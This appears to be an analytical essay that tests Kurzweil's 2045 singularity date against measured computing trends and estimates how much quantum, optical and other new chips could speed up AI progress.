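The likely explanation is a second, higher figure in the book. Kurzweil thought that $1,000 would probably buy about 10^20 calculations per second in the early 2030s if people used specialised chips and borrowed idle computers over the internet. Starting from that figure gives a doubling time of just over eight months, close to the formula's. The billionfold total for 2045 therefore seems to include a thousandfold gain from specialised chips and borrowed computers, which the simple version of the argument leaves out.

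AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the brains of everyone alive with the computing power built in one year, when he should compare them with all the computers in use. This matters little, because computing power per dollar on his curve grows about 2.7-fold a year by 2045, so all the computers ever built would have only about 1.6 times the power of those built that year.

### Why a billion?

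So far the calculation estimates how much computing power people will build, but it doesn't show why 10^35 calculations per second should amount to a singularity. Kurzweil says the singularity will not come in the early 2030s, because computing power equal to humanity's does not yet mean a profound expansion of intelligence. He thinks a billion times that much does, so he chooses 2045.

He gives no reason for choosing a billion. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) asks why the threshold is not a million or a trillion. If the growth rate in the 2001 formula holds and the billionfold level is reached in 2045, the millionfold level is reached in about 2038 and the trillionfold level in about 2052. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. On that reading, 2045 is the latest plausible date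 under Kurzweil's assumptions, and the event could come at any time in the preceding decade or more.

Calculations alone also do not produce intelligence. Kurzweil estimates that the atoms in a one-kilogram stone go through about 10^42 changes of state per second, which he is willing to count as calculations. That is ten million times the threshold for 2045. He says the stone is no use as a computer because nothing organises the activity. The same reasoning applies to a warehouse of processors without suitable programs.

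Kurzweil knows this, which is why his plan includes reverse-engineering the brain. He argues that knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially, and that scanner resolution doubles every year. AI Impacts replies that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware, so he hasn't shown that the software will be ready in time. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, also disputed Kurzweil's claim. Sharper scans don't necessarily bring better understanding, just as an engineer could photograph every transistor in an unfamiliar chip and still not know what program it was running.

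### 2029 is a separate forecast

Kurzweil also predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029, a date people often confuse with 2045. The 2029 forecast requires only enough hardware to imitate one brain, plus the software. In 2005 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach the necessary power by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, computers would then pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person.

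In the dialogue about the book, Kurzweil describes human-level machine intelligence as "just the precursor" to the singularity. Machines would then redesign themselves, in something close to Good's intelligence explosion. When asked for a date, though, he gives 2045 and cites the billionfold total. He never estimates how long a redesign cycle would take or how many would be needed. An AI system that passed a demanding Turing test tomorrow would fulfill his forecast for 2029 early without changing his calculation of 2045.

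His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates and puts more weight on the merger of brains and machines. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the 2045 singularity now depends on connecting brains to computers through millions of channels, perhaps tens of millions, so that AI becomes an extension of a person's mind. Kurzweil expects the connection to expand human intelligence a millionfold. That gain is relative to people without the connection, so it does not revise his earlier figure of a billion, which compared a year's new computers with all of humanity.

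*Halfway to the Singularity* also notes that the new book still emphasises falling computing costs but avoids forecasting them in numbers. Kurzweil therefore keeps the 2045 date without the forecast that originally produced it. A faster computer also matters less in the new version, because a processor cannot supply the millions of channels into the brain.

### Has computing kept to the curve?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, around 2023. His formula gives about 1.1 × 10^16 for that year. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the actual figure was about a hundredth of the predicted one, even on Kurzweil's own data.

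Kurzweil's recent figures support this. The last entry in the 2024 book's list of record-setting computers is a Google chip from 2023, which he has said performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one-eightieth of what the formula predicted. He has also cited a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion per dollar, which is still less than one-fortieth of the formula's value for 2024.

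The shortfall remains when both sides of the comparison count the same kind of calculation. The 2001 essay says that its figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations that neural networks use, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Google designed its chip for neural networks, so it does these simple calculations too. Testing the forecast with an ordinary office processor would exaggerate the shortfall.

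*super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a different conclusion. It adds a 2023 graphics chip to Kurzweil's old chart and finds that the trend has continued essentially unabated since 1900. The disagreement is partly about scale, because the formula covers 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023, and a point that is two orders too low sits less than a tenth of the chart's height below the curve. That is a good fit for a summary of the past, but an eightyfold error matters when dating an event because it amounts to several years of progress.

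The growth rate matters more than the gap in any one year, because the 2045 date requires growth to keep speeding up. By 2023, the formula has computing power per dollar doubling every eleven months. The measurements are much slower:

- The economist William Nordhaus, in the working paper *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer power grew by close to 50% a year on average between 1940 and 2002.
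- AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that the number of instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, which is 51% a year.
- Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips between 2023 and 2025 was 49% a year.

These studies measure different machines in different ways, so their close agreement is partly luck. But all three imply a doubling time of about 1.7 years, and none suggests that the doubling time had fallen below a year by the 2020s.

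The longer record can be read in more than one way. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that every measure of computing it examined improved faster than exponentially over a long enough period, which supports Kurzweil. But the data could not show which kind of faster-than-exponential growth it was, and only some kinds reach infinity at a finite date. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Slow growth before a break and fast growth after it would also make a chart of the whole century bend upwards. The bend would then reflect one change in the 1940s and give no reason to expect further acceleration.

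Some evidence from the years around Kurzweil's book does show acceleration. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López of the world's total computing capacity. That capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. If this pattern continued, capacity would reach roughly Kurzweil's 10^35 in the mid-2040s. But total capacity grows when people buy more computers as well as when computers improve, and the essay presents it as doubtful that a trend from 1986 to 2007 can be extended to 2045.

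If price-performance grows by 50% a year from the Google chip's level in 2023, $1,000 will buy about 10^18 calculations per second in 2045. With a trillion dollars of spending, the computers built that year would have about ten times the power of all human brains, instead of Kurzweil's billion times. Price-performance would reach his figure of 10^26 in about 2090. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes 10^15 or 10^16 as much more likely for 2045. That range seems too low, since even 10^16 would require the doubling time to lengthen to about three and a half years.

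AI may still become extraordinarily capable well before 2090. If it does, the reason will be something this calculation leaves out, such as better algorithms or much larger budgets.

### Modis and the levelling-off problem

Kurzweil also supports his law with a much longer history. He plots how long ago key events happened, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time until the next event. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, who later became one of the best-known critics of the singularity, helped to assemble this evidence by condensing lists of such events into 28 clusters.

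One of Modis's objections is that the choice of milestones is subjective. Kurzweil answers that his selection does not matter, because fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same acceleration. (Two of the fifteen are Modis's.) This is a good answer to the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but a weaker one to the possibility that all fifteen lists share a bias. People know more about recent centuries and tend to find them more important, so a scholar making a list in 1500 would probably have found milestones becoming more frequent towards 1500.

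The chart's design adds to the problem. Every event on the list has already happened, so the gap between an event from 1,000 years ago and the next one cannot be longer than 1,000 years, and for an event from ten years ago the limit is ten. Gaps near the present must therefore be short, whatever the true pace of change.

Kurzweil derives the 2045 date from computing costs, so none of this affects it directly, but Modis's other objection does. He argues that growth in nature and society follows S-curves, so what looks like endless exponential growth is the early part of a curve that will level off. Kurzweil agrees about individual technologies, but replies that a new paradigm takes over each time one levels off. He adds that physical limits are remote, and estimates that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^42 calculations per second without producing much heat.

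Computing is still far enough from its physical limits to leave room for improvement, but engineers may not find a way to use that room in time. Computing has gone through five paradigms, so a new one has taken over only four times. Successive S-curves can also form a larger S-curve if each new technology adds less than the one before. The measurements so far do not clearly support either man. Growth of 50% a year is still exponential, so computing has not levelled off, but the measurements do not show the steadily shortening doubling time that Kurzweil's law requires.

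### What a sixth paradigm would change

Kurzweil's model has no separate term for a new kind of computer, which counts only as an addition to W, the stock of knowledge. The fitted formula continues past the expected end of Moore's law. If a sixth paradigm kept computing power on the formula's curve, that would be good evidence for his theory of how technologies replace one another, but the predicted date would still be 2045.

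If price-performance has grown by 50% a year since the Google chip of 2023, it is now about 1/250 of what the formula requires for 2026. To put computing back on schedule, a new machine would have to do about 250 times as much work for the same money, and do so across computing tasks in general. Its successors would then have to keep doubling computing power per dollar every ten or eleven months, and eventually faster.

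Someone who thinks current trends lead to 10^26 in about 2090 can say without contradiction that such a machine would bring that date forward. But the gain would be relative to the measured trend, and even a gain of several decades might leave the date later than 2045.

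## Measuring what a new kind of computer speeds up

Publicized speed-ups for quantum computers far exceed the 250-fold improvement that would put computing back on Kurzweil's curve. In December 2024, Google announced that its Willow chip had finished in under five minutes a calculation that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10^25 years. The ratio of those times is about 10^30, but it describes a single task, while the speed-up factor k measures how much more AI work the same money buys. Estimating k from this ratio requires knowing what the task was, whether the classical machine used the best method, what each machine costs to run, and how much of AI work consists of that task.

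### What the record-breaking chips calculated

Google made its first claim of this kind in 2019, for a chip called Sycamore that completed a task called random circuit sampling in 200 seconds. Google's *What our quantum computing milestone means* put the time at thousands of years on the most powerful supercomputers, and the accompanying paper in Nature gave a figure of 10,000 years. In random circuit sampling, the chip applies a random sequence of operations to its qubits and then measures them, producing a string of zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right frequencies over many repetitions. A classical computer has to simulate the qubits to do this, and the number of possible states doubles with every qubit added.

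Google chose a task that suits a quantum chip. *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip* describes the task as the hardest benchmark for classical computers that a quantum computer can run today. It is also a first test, since a chip that fails it is unlikely to manage anything more complex. Google adds that the benchmark has no known real-world applications.

The classical time is an estimate, and a better method can reduce it. In 2022 the physicists Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang used a better method to complete the Sycamore task in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. This cut Sycamore's advantage in running time from a factor of about 1.6 billion to about 270. Google expects classical methods to get faster at Willow's benchmark too, but thinks quantum chips will stay well ahead.

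Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, explain why random circuit sampling is unlikely to become useful. If the quality of an answer makes a difference in the real world, people can use that difference to check the answer. Researchers believe that nobody can efficiently check samples from a large random circuit, even with a second quantum computer. (Generating certified random numbers may be an exception.)

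Willow's other result matters more for future machines. Qubits lose their information easily, so engineers spread one protected "logical" qubit over a grid of physical ones. Adding physical qubits usually adds errors. On Willow, the logical qubit's error rate halved when the grid grew from 3×3 to 5×5, and halved again at 7×7. This is good evidence that large, reliable quantum computers are possible, though it doesn't show what they would be useful for.

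In October 2025, Google announced an experiment called Quantum Echoes. According to The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI Shows 13,000× Speedup Over World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2025), a 65-qubit processor ran a physics simulation 13,000 times faster than the American supercomputer Frontier. Quantum Computing Report explains that the chip runs a sequence of operations, disturbs one qubit, then runs the sequence backwards and measures the resulting "echo". The answer is a number that a second quantum computer could reproduce, so the usual objection to random sampling doesn't apply. Google's team hopes the method will help chemists study molecules with nuclear magnetic resonance. The 13,000-fold speedup is far smaller than 10^30, but it is much closer to a practical use.

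Several similar claims did not last. Babbush and colleagues recount that IBM and the quantum computing company D-Wave announced advantages in 2024, and that other groups soon challenged them with fairly standard classical methods. Researchers also simulated a 2025 result from Quantinuum, another quantum computer maker.

In 2026, researchers put more effort into showing that the quantum answer is right. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, from July, presents three such experiments. In one, researchers from IBM and the University of Chicago began with a circuit that classical computers can still simulate, then added operations that make simulation hard but leave the built-in error checks intact. Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) gives revised figures of 64 logical qubits and 1,389 accepted samples in 14.5 minutes, with the whole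 campaign, including validation runs, taking about five hours. Later studies extended what classical computers can simulate, so the comparison between quantum and classical computers is still open.

A test later in the year used IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip on another benchmark with no direct scientific or industrial use. Techno-Science's *Um cálculo que levaria um século foi realizado em apenas 19 segundos* reports that the chip produced a million samples in 19 seconds, while the classical method studied would take an estimated 110 years on Frontier, about 180 million times as long.

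RBC-Ukraine's *Межа можливостей ПК* describes a different kind of contest, in which Quantinuum's H2 computer took part. The experimenters secretly divide all possible answers into two equal groups. A player receives something from the first group and has to return a member of the second. The classical player gets a single item, whereas the quantum player gets a superposition (a quantum combination) of the whole group. The quantum computer wins, but partly because it receives a kind of input that a classical computer can't use. A ratio of running times from such a game wouldn't apply to a job where both machines start from the same files.

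### Where quantum algorithms save steps

Current quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform elementary operations faster than classical machines, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*, a 2025 workshop report. The report concludes that any quantum advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

Factoring large numbers is the most famous case. The best known classical methods take time that grows almost exponentially with the number of digits, while the time for Shor's quantum algorithm grows only as a modest power of it. Shor's algorithm works by finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of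 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the sequence is far too long for a classical computer to search for the repeat. A quantum computer can put many terms in superposition and make them interfere to reveal the repeat length.

Simulating quantum systems is the other main case. A full description of 50 interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^50 numbers, or about a million billion. Each additional particle doubles that count. A quantum computer can represent the same system with 50 qubits, because the qubits obey the same physics as the particles.

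Both cases depend on some special structure in the problem. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) cites a result that, for a large class of problems without such structure, no quantum algorithm can achieve more than a fourth-power reduction in the number of steps. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's related conjecture, which establishes that exponential savings in how often an algorithm reads its input also require structure. A quantum computer therefore does not make every program exponentially faster.

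Babbush and colleagues list fifteen problems for which they know of both a better-than-quadratic quantum speedup on typical cases and a way to generate unlimited numbers of such cases. Most come from number theory, algebra and cryptography, and the list does not include training a neural network. Three of the problems resemble data analysis, such as finding communities in a network. For these three, the number of steps a classical computer needs is roughly the fourth power of the number a quantum computer needs.

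### Grover's search, with the overheads included

Grover's algorithm has the widest use, but its gain is much smaller. It searches an unsorted collection of N items in about √N steps. It starts with every item in superposition at equal strength. Each step flips the sign of the item that passes the test, then makes that item slightly stronger and the others slightly weaker. Measuring the qubits after the right number of steps almost certainly gives the right item. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) gives this number as π/(4√p), where p is the proportion of items that pass.

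If only one of a trillion items passes a test, a classical computer checking them one by one needs about 500 billion checks on average to find it. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000 steps, roughly 640,000 times fewer.

The running times are much closer together. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a basic logic operation would take about 170 microseconds on an error-corrected machine with superconducting qubits, because it needs about 165 rounds of error checking at one microsecond each. An ordinary processor completes a clock cycle in a third of a nanosecond, about 500,000 times faster. If each step of an algorithm takes 100 such operations, a step lasts 17 milliseconds on the quantum machine and 33 nanoseconds on the ordinary processor.

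At those speeds, the quantum search takes 3.7 hours and the classical search takes 4.6 hours on one processor core. The 640,000-fold saving in steps makes the quantum search only about 1.2 times as fast. The classical search is also easy to split across cores, so 3,000 of them would finish it in under six seconds.

The quantum computer does better on larger searches, because the classical time grows in proportion to N and the quantum time only in proportion to √N. But a larger search also takes longer. Let t_Q and t_C be the times for one quantum and one classical step, S the number of classical cores working in parallel, and d the power by which the quantum algorithm reduces the number of steps (2 for Grover). Babbush and colleagues show that the two machines draw level when the calculation takes

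T* = t_Q × (S × t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

The table applies this formula to the steps of 17 milliseconds and 33 nanoseconds.

| Quantum gain in steps | Break-even time against one core | Against 3,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 2.4 hours | 10 months |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 12 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 1.4 seconds | 20 seconds |

These figures favour the quantum computer, because few useful checks take only 100 operations. For a realistic optimisation problem, the same paper puts the quantum step at 440 milliseconds and the classical one at 7 nanoseconds, which gives a break-even time of 320 days against a single core. Faster hardware would help a lot, since for a quadratic gain the break-even time is proportional to the square of t_Q. But even with quantum operations ten times faster, the quantum computer would need to run for about 26 years on this problem to break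 even with 3,000 cores.

Running quantum computers in parallel speeds up a search less than running classical computers in parallel does. *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) points out that Grover's gain applies only to steps done one after another. If a hundred classical computers each search a hundredth of the possibilities, they finish a hundred times faster than one would. Dividing the search among a hundred quantum computers makes it only ten times faster than using one, because the time each takes depends on the square root of the size of its part.

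Dallaire-Demers works through a case where this matters, Bitcoin mining. Miners search for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a small enough output, which is the kind of search Grover's algorithm speeds up. But the network adds a block about every ten minutes, so a quantum miner would have to run enormous numbers of machines side by side. Dallaire-Demers estimates that, at the difficulty of January 2025, this would take about 10^23 physical qubits drawing 10^25 watts, compared with about 1.5 × 10^10 watts for the whole Bitcoin network.

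Earlier proofs showed that a constant rate of error in each check destroys the quadratic speedup of Grover's algorithm, but *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows that most of the speedup can survive if errors are rare enough and each affects only a few qubits. However, *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead* (2026) finds that the combined qubits and time needed for error correction per operation must rise as calculations get larger. Neither result makes a quadratic speedup likely to affect AI soon. Babbush and colleagues (2025) expect that practical advantages in the next two decades will probably require better than quadratic speedups.

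### What this means for machine learning

Most of the work in training an AI model is multiplying and adding numbers, often in a 16-bit format. Hoefler and colleagues compare how fast different machines can do this. One chip like Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, performs 195 trillion such operations a second. An optimistic future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits would perform 10,500. Today's AI programs would run nearly 20 billion times slower on it, so a quantum computer can help only with an algorithm that needs vastly fewer operations.

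Researchers have looked for one in linear algebra, which underlies most machine learning. A quantum algorithm from 2009, known as HHL after its three inventors, solves the system of equations Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers, b a list of known numbers and x the list of unknowns. With N unknowns, it can take a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of N instead of N itself. In a 2015 essay, Aaronson drew attention to the conditions that this gain depends on:

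- The computer must be able to load b quickly. Reading in N separate numbers already takes N steps.
- A must be sparse, with mostly zero entries, or have some other structure that makes it easy to apply.
- A must be well-conditioned, so that a small change in b does not cause a huge change in x.
- The user must want only a summary of x, since reading out all N of its entries also takes at least N steps.

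Ordinary neural-network training fails to meet at least two of these conditions. The tables of numbers in a language model are mostly not sparse, and training has to update all of them. Other uses might meet them all. But even though more than 4,000 papers have cited HHL, Babbush and colleagues know of no promising real-world case in which it gives a better-than-quadratic speedup.

Some apparent gains in machine learning have also come from comparing quantum algorithms with weak classical ones. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash found a quantum method for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical method. UT Austin relates that Aaronson asked his undergraduate student Ewin Tang to prove that no fast classical method could exist. Tang found one instead and presented it in a 2018 preprint, *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation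 systems* (Aaronson, *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*). The quantum method had assumed that the data were already stored in a special tree structure. Tang showed that a classical computer with the same structure could quickly pick out the most informative entries and work from those.

Tang later applied the idea more widely. dleykam (2021) explains in *a setback for quantum machine learning* that the quantum methods for clustering and principal component analysis (finding the main directions in which data vary) also lost their exponential advantage. They kept a polynomial advantage, which error correction may well cancel out.

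Quantum machine learning can have an advantage over classical methods in principle. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes a classification problem that Liu and colleagues built around the discrete logarithm, which Shor's algorithm computes quickly and no known classical method does. A quantum computer can learn to classify the examples accurately. If the discrete logarithm is as hard for classical computers as most experts think, a classical computer can do little better than guess, however much data it has. But the researchers deliberately built that calculation into the data, and whether natural data contain anything similar is an open question.

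Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim so far in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. Their method addresses the loading problem by never storing the dataset. Each example turns the qubits by a small angle as it arrives and is then discarded. These turns add up to a quantum representation of the data, from which the computer extracts a compact classical model. The researchers prove that for some tasks, including classification, a classical computer would need to be exponentially larger to match a small quantum one. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced ten thousand to a million times as much classical memory.

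However, the advantage is in memory, and classical memory is cheap. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which any phone can hold. The quantum computer still has to process every example, so a classical machine with enough memory takes a comparable time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the classical machine may even be faster in practice. The method would matter more for streams of data too large to store, such as those from particle colliders. It is an advance for classification and similar tasks, but the paper doesn't show that it would make a large language model cheaper to train.

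### The best case: chemistry and materials

Hartmut Neven, the founder of Google Quantum AI, believes that advanced AI will benefit from quantum computing in several ways, including training some kinds of model and collecting training data that classical machines can't produce. The second seems more promising. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using a quantum computer to simulate molecules or materials and training a classical AI model on the results. The quantum computer would do only the small part of the work that classical machines do badly, and GPUs would do the rest.

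This could work even with few quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues suggest that for some problems, such as mapping how electrons behave in a standard model of solids, a classical AI might learn the pattern from enough examples solved on a quantum computer, then need little further quantum computation. This would improve the AI's chemistry but would not speed up its training.

Chemistry and materials science also suit quantum computers, because a molecule takes little data to describe but an enormous amount of calculation to simulate, and the quantum speedup can be exponential. Hoefler and colleagues therefore consider these the most promising applications. If simulations led to a better insulator or conductor, ordinary computer chips could become cheaper or more efficient, which would benefit AI even if it never ran on a quantum computer.

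Today's machines are a long way from doing this. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that useful work in chemistry and materials will take between 10^9 and 10^12 quantum operations, compared with a few thousand in recent random-sampling experiments. If each operation took 170 microseconds and they ran one after another, 10^9 would take two days and 10^12 would take more than five years, so the larger calculations need faster or more parallel machines. At the end of 2025, Babbush and colleagues could not name any quantum application in use that had a conclusive advantage on a problem of practical importance.

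Simulation is also only one stage in making a better chip. Someone still has to produce the material, check that it survives manufacturing, and refit part of a factory to use it.

### Other new chips

The same test applies to any new hardware, not only to quantum computers, which attract the most attention. Specialised AI processors have the best record. In 2017, Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported that the company's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip designed for neural networks, ran the models in Google's data centres on average 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time. This was a large gain on real AI work, although the chip could only run models, not train them, and the comparison left out purchase prices. GPU makers have since built similar circuits into their own chips, so a new processor now has to beat much stronger GPUs.

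Neuromorphic chips borrow features from the brain, such as keeping memory and calculation close together. IBM's NorthPole, which Dharmendra Modha and colleagues described in 2023, classified 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with comparable technology. Like Google's first chip, it runs trained models but does not train them. The 25-fold gain was in energy efficiency, and energy is only part of the cost of AI computing.

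Optical chips calculate with light. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported an optical processor that ran several standard AI models nearly as accurately as electronic chips, at about 65 trillion operations per second. The A100, a five-year-old GPU, has a peak of 312 trillion in a similar format and uses about five times the power, so the two chips use about the same energy per operation. That is impressive for a new technology, but it is no reason to put k above 1.

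Thermodynamic chips use the random fluctuations in a circuit to do calculations that involve chance. In 2025, Normal Computing published results from a prototype with eight connected circuits, which drew random samples and inverted eight-by-eight matrices. An ordinary laptop inverts a matrix of that size almost instantly. The company expects much larger versions to have an advantage, but k can't be determined from such a projection.

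### From one task to the whole workload

A gain on one task spreads to a whole workload according to Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Let p be the share of AI spending that goes on work the new machine can take over, and s the number of times more of that work it does for the same money. Something that used to cost 1 now costs (1 − p) for the unchanged part and p/s for the rest. The speed-up factor is therefore

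k = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the new machine is a million times faster at 5% of the work, the overall speedup k is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If it is a million times faster at 90%, k is only about 10, because the other 10% then takes up nearly all the remaining time.

| Share of the work (p) | k if s = 10 | k if s = 1,000 | k if s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
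| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once s is large, increasing it further barely changes k, so an accurate estimate of p is more useful than an accurate estimate of s. For random circuit sampling, p is zero because no AI system needs the samples, so k is exactly 1 whether Willow's advantage is a thousand or 10^30. A new machine would have to take over at least 99.6% of the work to raise k to 250, the factor that would return computing to Kurzweil's curve.

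s has to account for price. If a quantum computer finishes a chemistry calculation 10,000 times faster than a group of GPUs but costs 100 times as much per hour, s is 100. If such calculations make up 5% of a laboratory's computing budget, k is only 1.05.

Amdahl's law treats the mix of work as fixed, but when a calculation becomes a million times faster, people do far more of it and find new uses for it. Babbush and colleagues mention a more optimistic formula, Gustafson's law, which assumes that users enlarge their problems to fill the machine they have. That assumption is reasonable for chemistry, where fast and accurate simulation could change what researchers attempt. For an estimate of k, though, the extra calculations count only if they help to produce better AI, and a laboratory's progress on its next model does not grow in proportion to the number of simulations it runs.

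A modest improvement to ordinary chips can therefore matter more than a much larger one elsewhere. If quantum simulation led to a material that let every AI chip do 30% more work for the same money, p would be close to 100% and k about 1.3. That would affect AI more than a millionfold gain on 5% of the work.

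## Turning a gain in computing power into years

To convert the speed-up factor k into a claim about the date of the singularity, we need to know how fast computing was improving anyway. A machine k times better than today's is ahead of its time by however long ordinary progress would have taken to produce it.

### The shift rule

Suppose computing power stands at A and doubles every D years, and that some event will happen when it reaches a level L. Without the new machine, the wait is

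T = D × log2(L/A)

where log2(x) is the number of doublings that multiply something by x. A machine that raises computing power to kA cuts the wait to D × log2(L/(kA)). The difference between the two waits is

years gained = D × log2(k)

A thousandfold jump in computing power is almost exactly ten doublings, so if computing power normally doubles every two years, the jump gains about 20 years. More generally, if computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a k-fold jump gains log(k)/log(g) years.

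The number of years by which a jump brings the singularity forward doesn't depend on the level L, as long as the jump doesn't reach L at once. Two people who disagree about how much computing power a singularity needs can therefore still agree on the number of years, provided they agree on the trend. The table shows how much the number of years changes with the trend.

| Trend | Growth per year | k = 1.3 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
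|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's projection, from 10^17 to 10^26 in 14 years | 4.4-fold | 2 months | 1.6 years | 4.7 years | 9.3 years |
| The same, starting from his higher figure of 10^20 | 2.7-fold | 3 months | 2.3 years | 7.0 years | 14 years |
| Price-performance doubling every two years | 1.41-fold | 9 months | 6.6 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips as measured by Epoch AI | 1.49-fold | 8 months | 5.8 years | 17 years | 35 years |
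| Training compute of large language models | 5-fold | 2 months | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| The same, with software efficiency tripling each year | 15-fold | 5 weeks | 10 months | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

Kurzweil's projection in the first row covers nine factors of ten in 14 years. A thousandfold jump is three of those factors, so it gains a third of that time, or about five years. The measured price-performance of AI chips grows more slowly, at an uncertain rate of 36% to 66% a year, so the same jump gains between 14 and 22 years.

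The tripling in the last row is close to an estimate by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their margin of error, from 5 to 14 months, puts the yearly gain between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

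A thousandfold jump in computing power saves between 2.6 and 20 years, depending on which trend in the table it is compared with. A faster trend would have delivered the same improvement sooner without the new machine, so the jump saves less time. Training compute grows faster than price-performance because AI companies also spend more each year, and effective compute grows faster still because their programs also improve.

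Which row to use depends on the forecast. If the singularity arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, the price-performance rows apply. If it arrives when enough effective compute has gone into a single AI system, the last row applies, at least while budgets keep growing, which may not be for long. If budgets alone made up the difference between 49% and fivefold annual growth, they would have to more than triple every year, and a $1 billion project would grow to $1.4 trillion within six years.

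If budgets stopped growing while chips and software continued to improve, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold jump would gain 4.6 years instead of 2.6. The gain is larger only because slower growth makes the wait longer. A goal of a million times today's effective compute is 5.1 years away at fifteenfold annual growth and 9.2 years away at 4.5-fold growth, and the jump halves the wait in both cases.

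The measured trend reaches Kurzweil's price-performance threshold only in about 2090. A thousandfold jump would bring that forward to about 2073. Reaching the threshold by 2045 would take a roughly hundred-million-fold jump.

Under the rule, a small k also gives a very short time. A machine that speeds up only 5% of AI work has a k of 1.05, which equals about six weeks of progress on the price-performance trend and about a week on the effective-compute trend.

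The conversion can go wrong when speeds are measured in different units. Huang's law describes how quickly Nvidia's chips get faster, and Epoch AI lists its doubling time as 1.08 years. At that rate, a thousandfold jump would be worth about 11 years. But as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out, the law compares operations on 16-bit numbers with operations on numbers as short as 4 bits, which can do less. The paper's own estimate of progress is little more than half that of Huang's law. Epoch avoids this problem in its 49% figure by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on.

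### Jumps that last and jumps that don't

The shift rule assumes that progress continues at its old rate from the new, higher level, which might not be true of a new kind of computer. Suppose the new computer is a thousand times better at first but never improves, while ordinary chips keep improving by 49% a year. The ordinary chips catch up after 17 years. The new computer puts a goal that needs 900 times today's computing power within reach at once, but it doesn't bring forward a goal that needs 2,000 times today's power, which ordinary chips would reach in 19 years anyway.

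A discovery could also raise the growth rate without an immediate jump. Suppose it cuts the doubling time from two years to one. If the goal requires a million times today's computing power, this saves 20 of the 40 years, the same as a thousandfold jump. If the goal requires a billion times today's power, the faster growth saves 30 of the 60 years, while the jump still saves 20. Faster growth saves more time the more distant the goal is, so in this example it saves more than the jump only for goals beyond a million times today's power.

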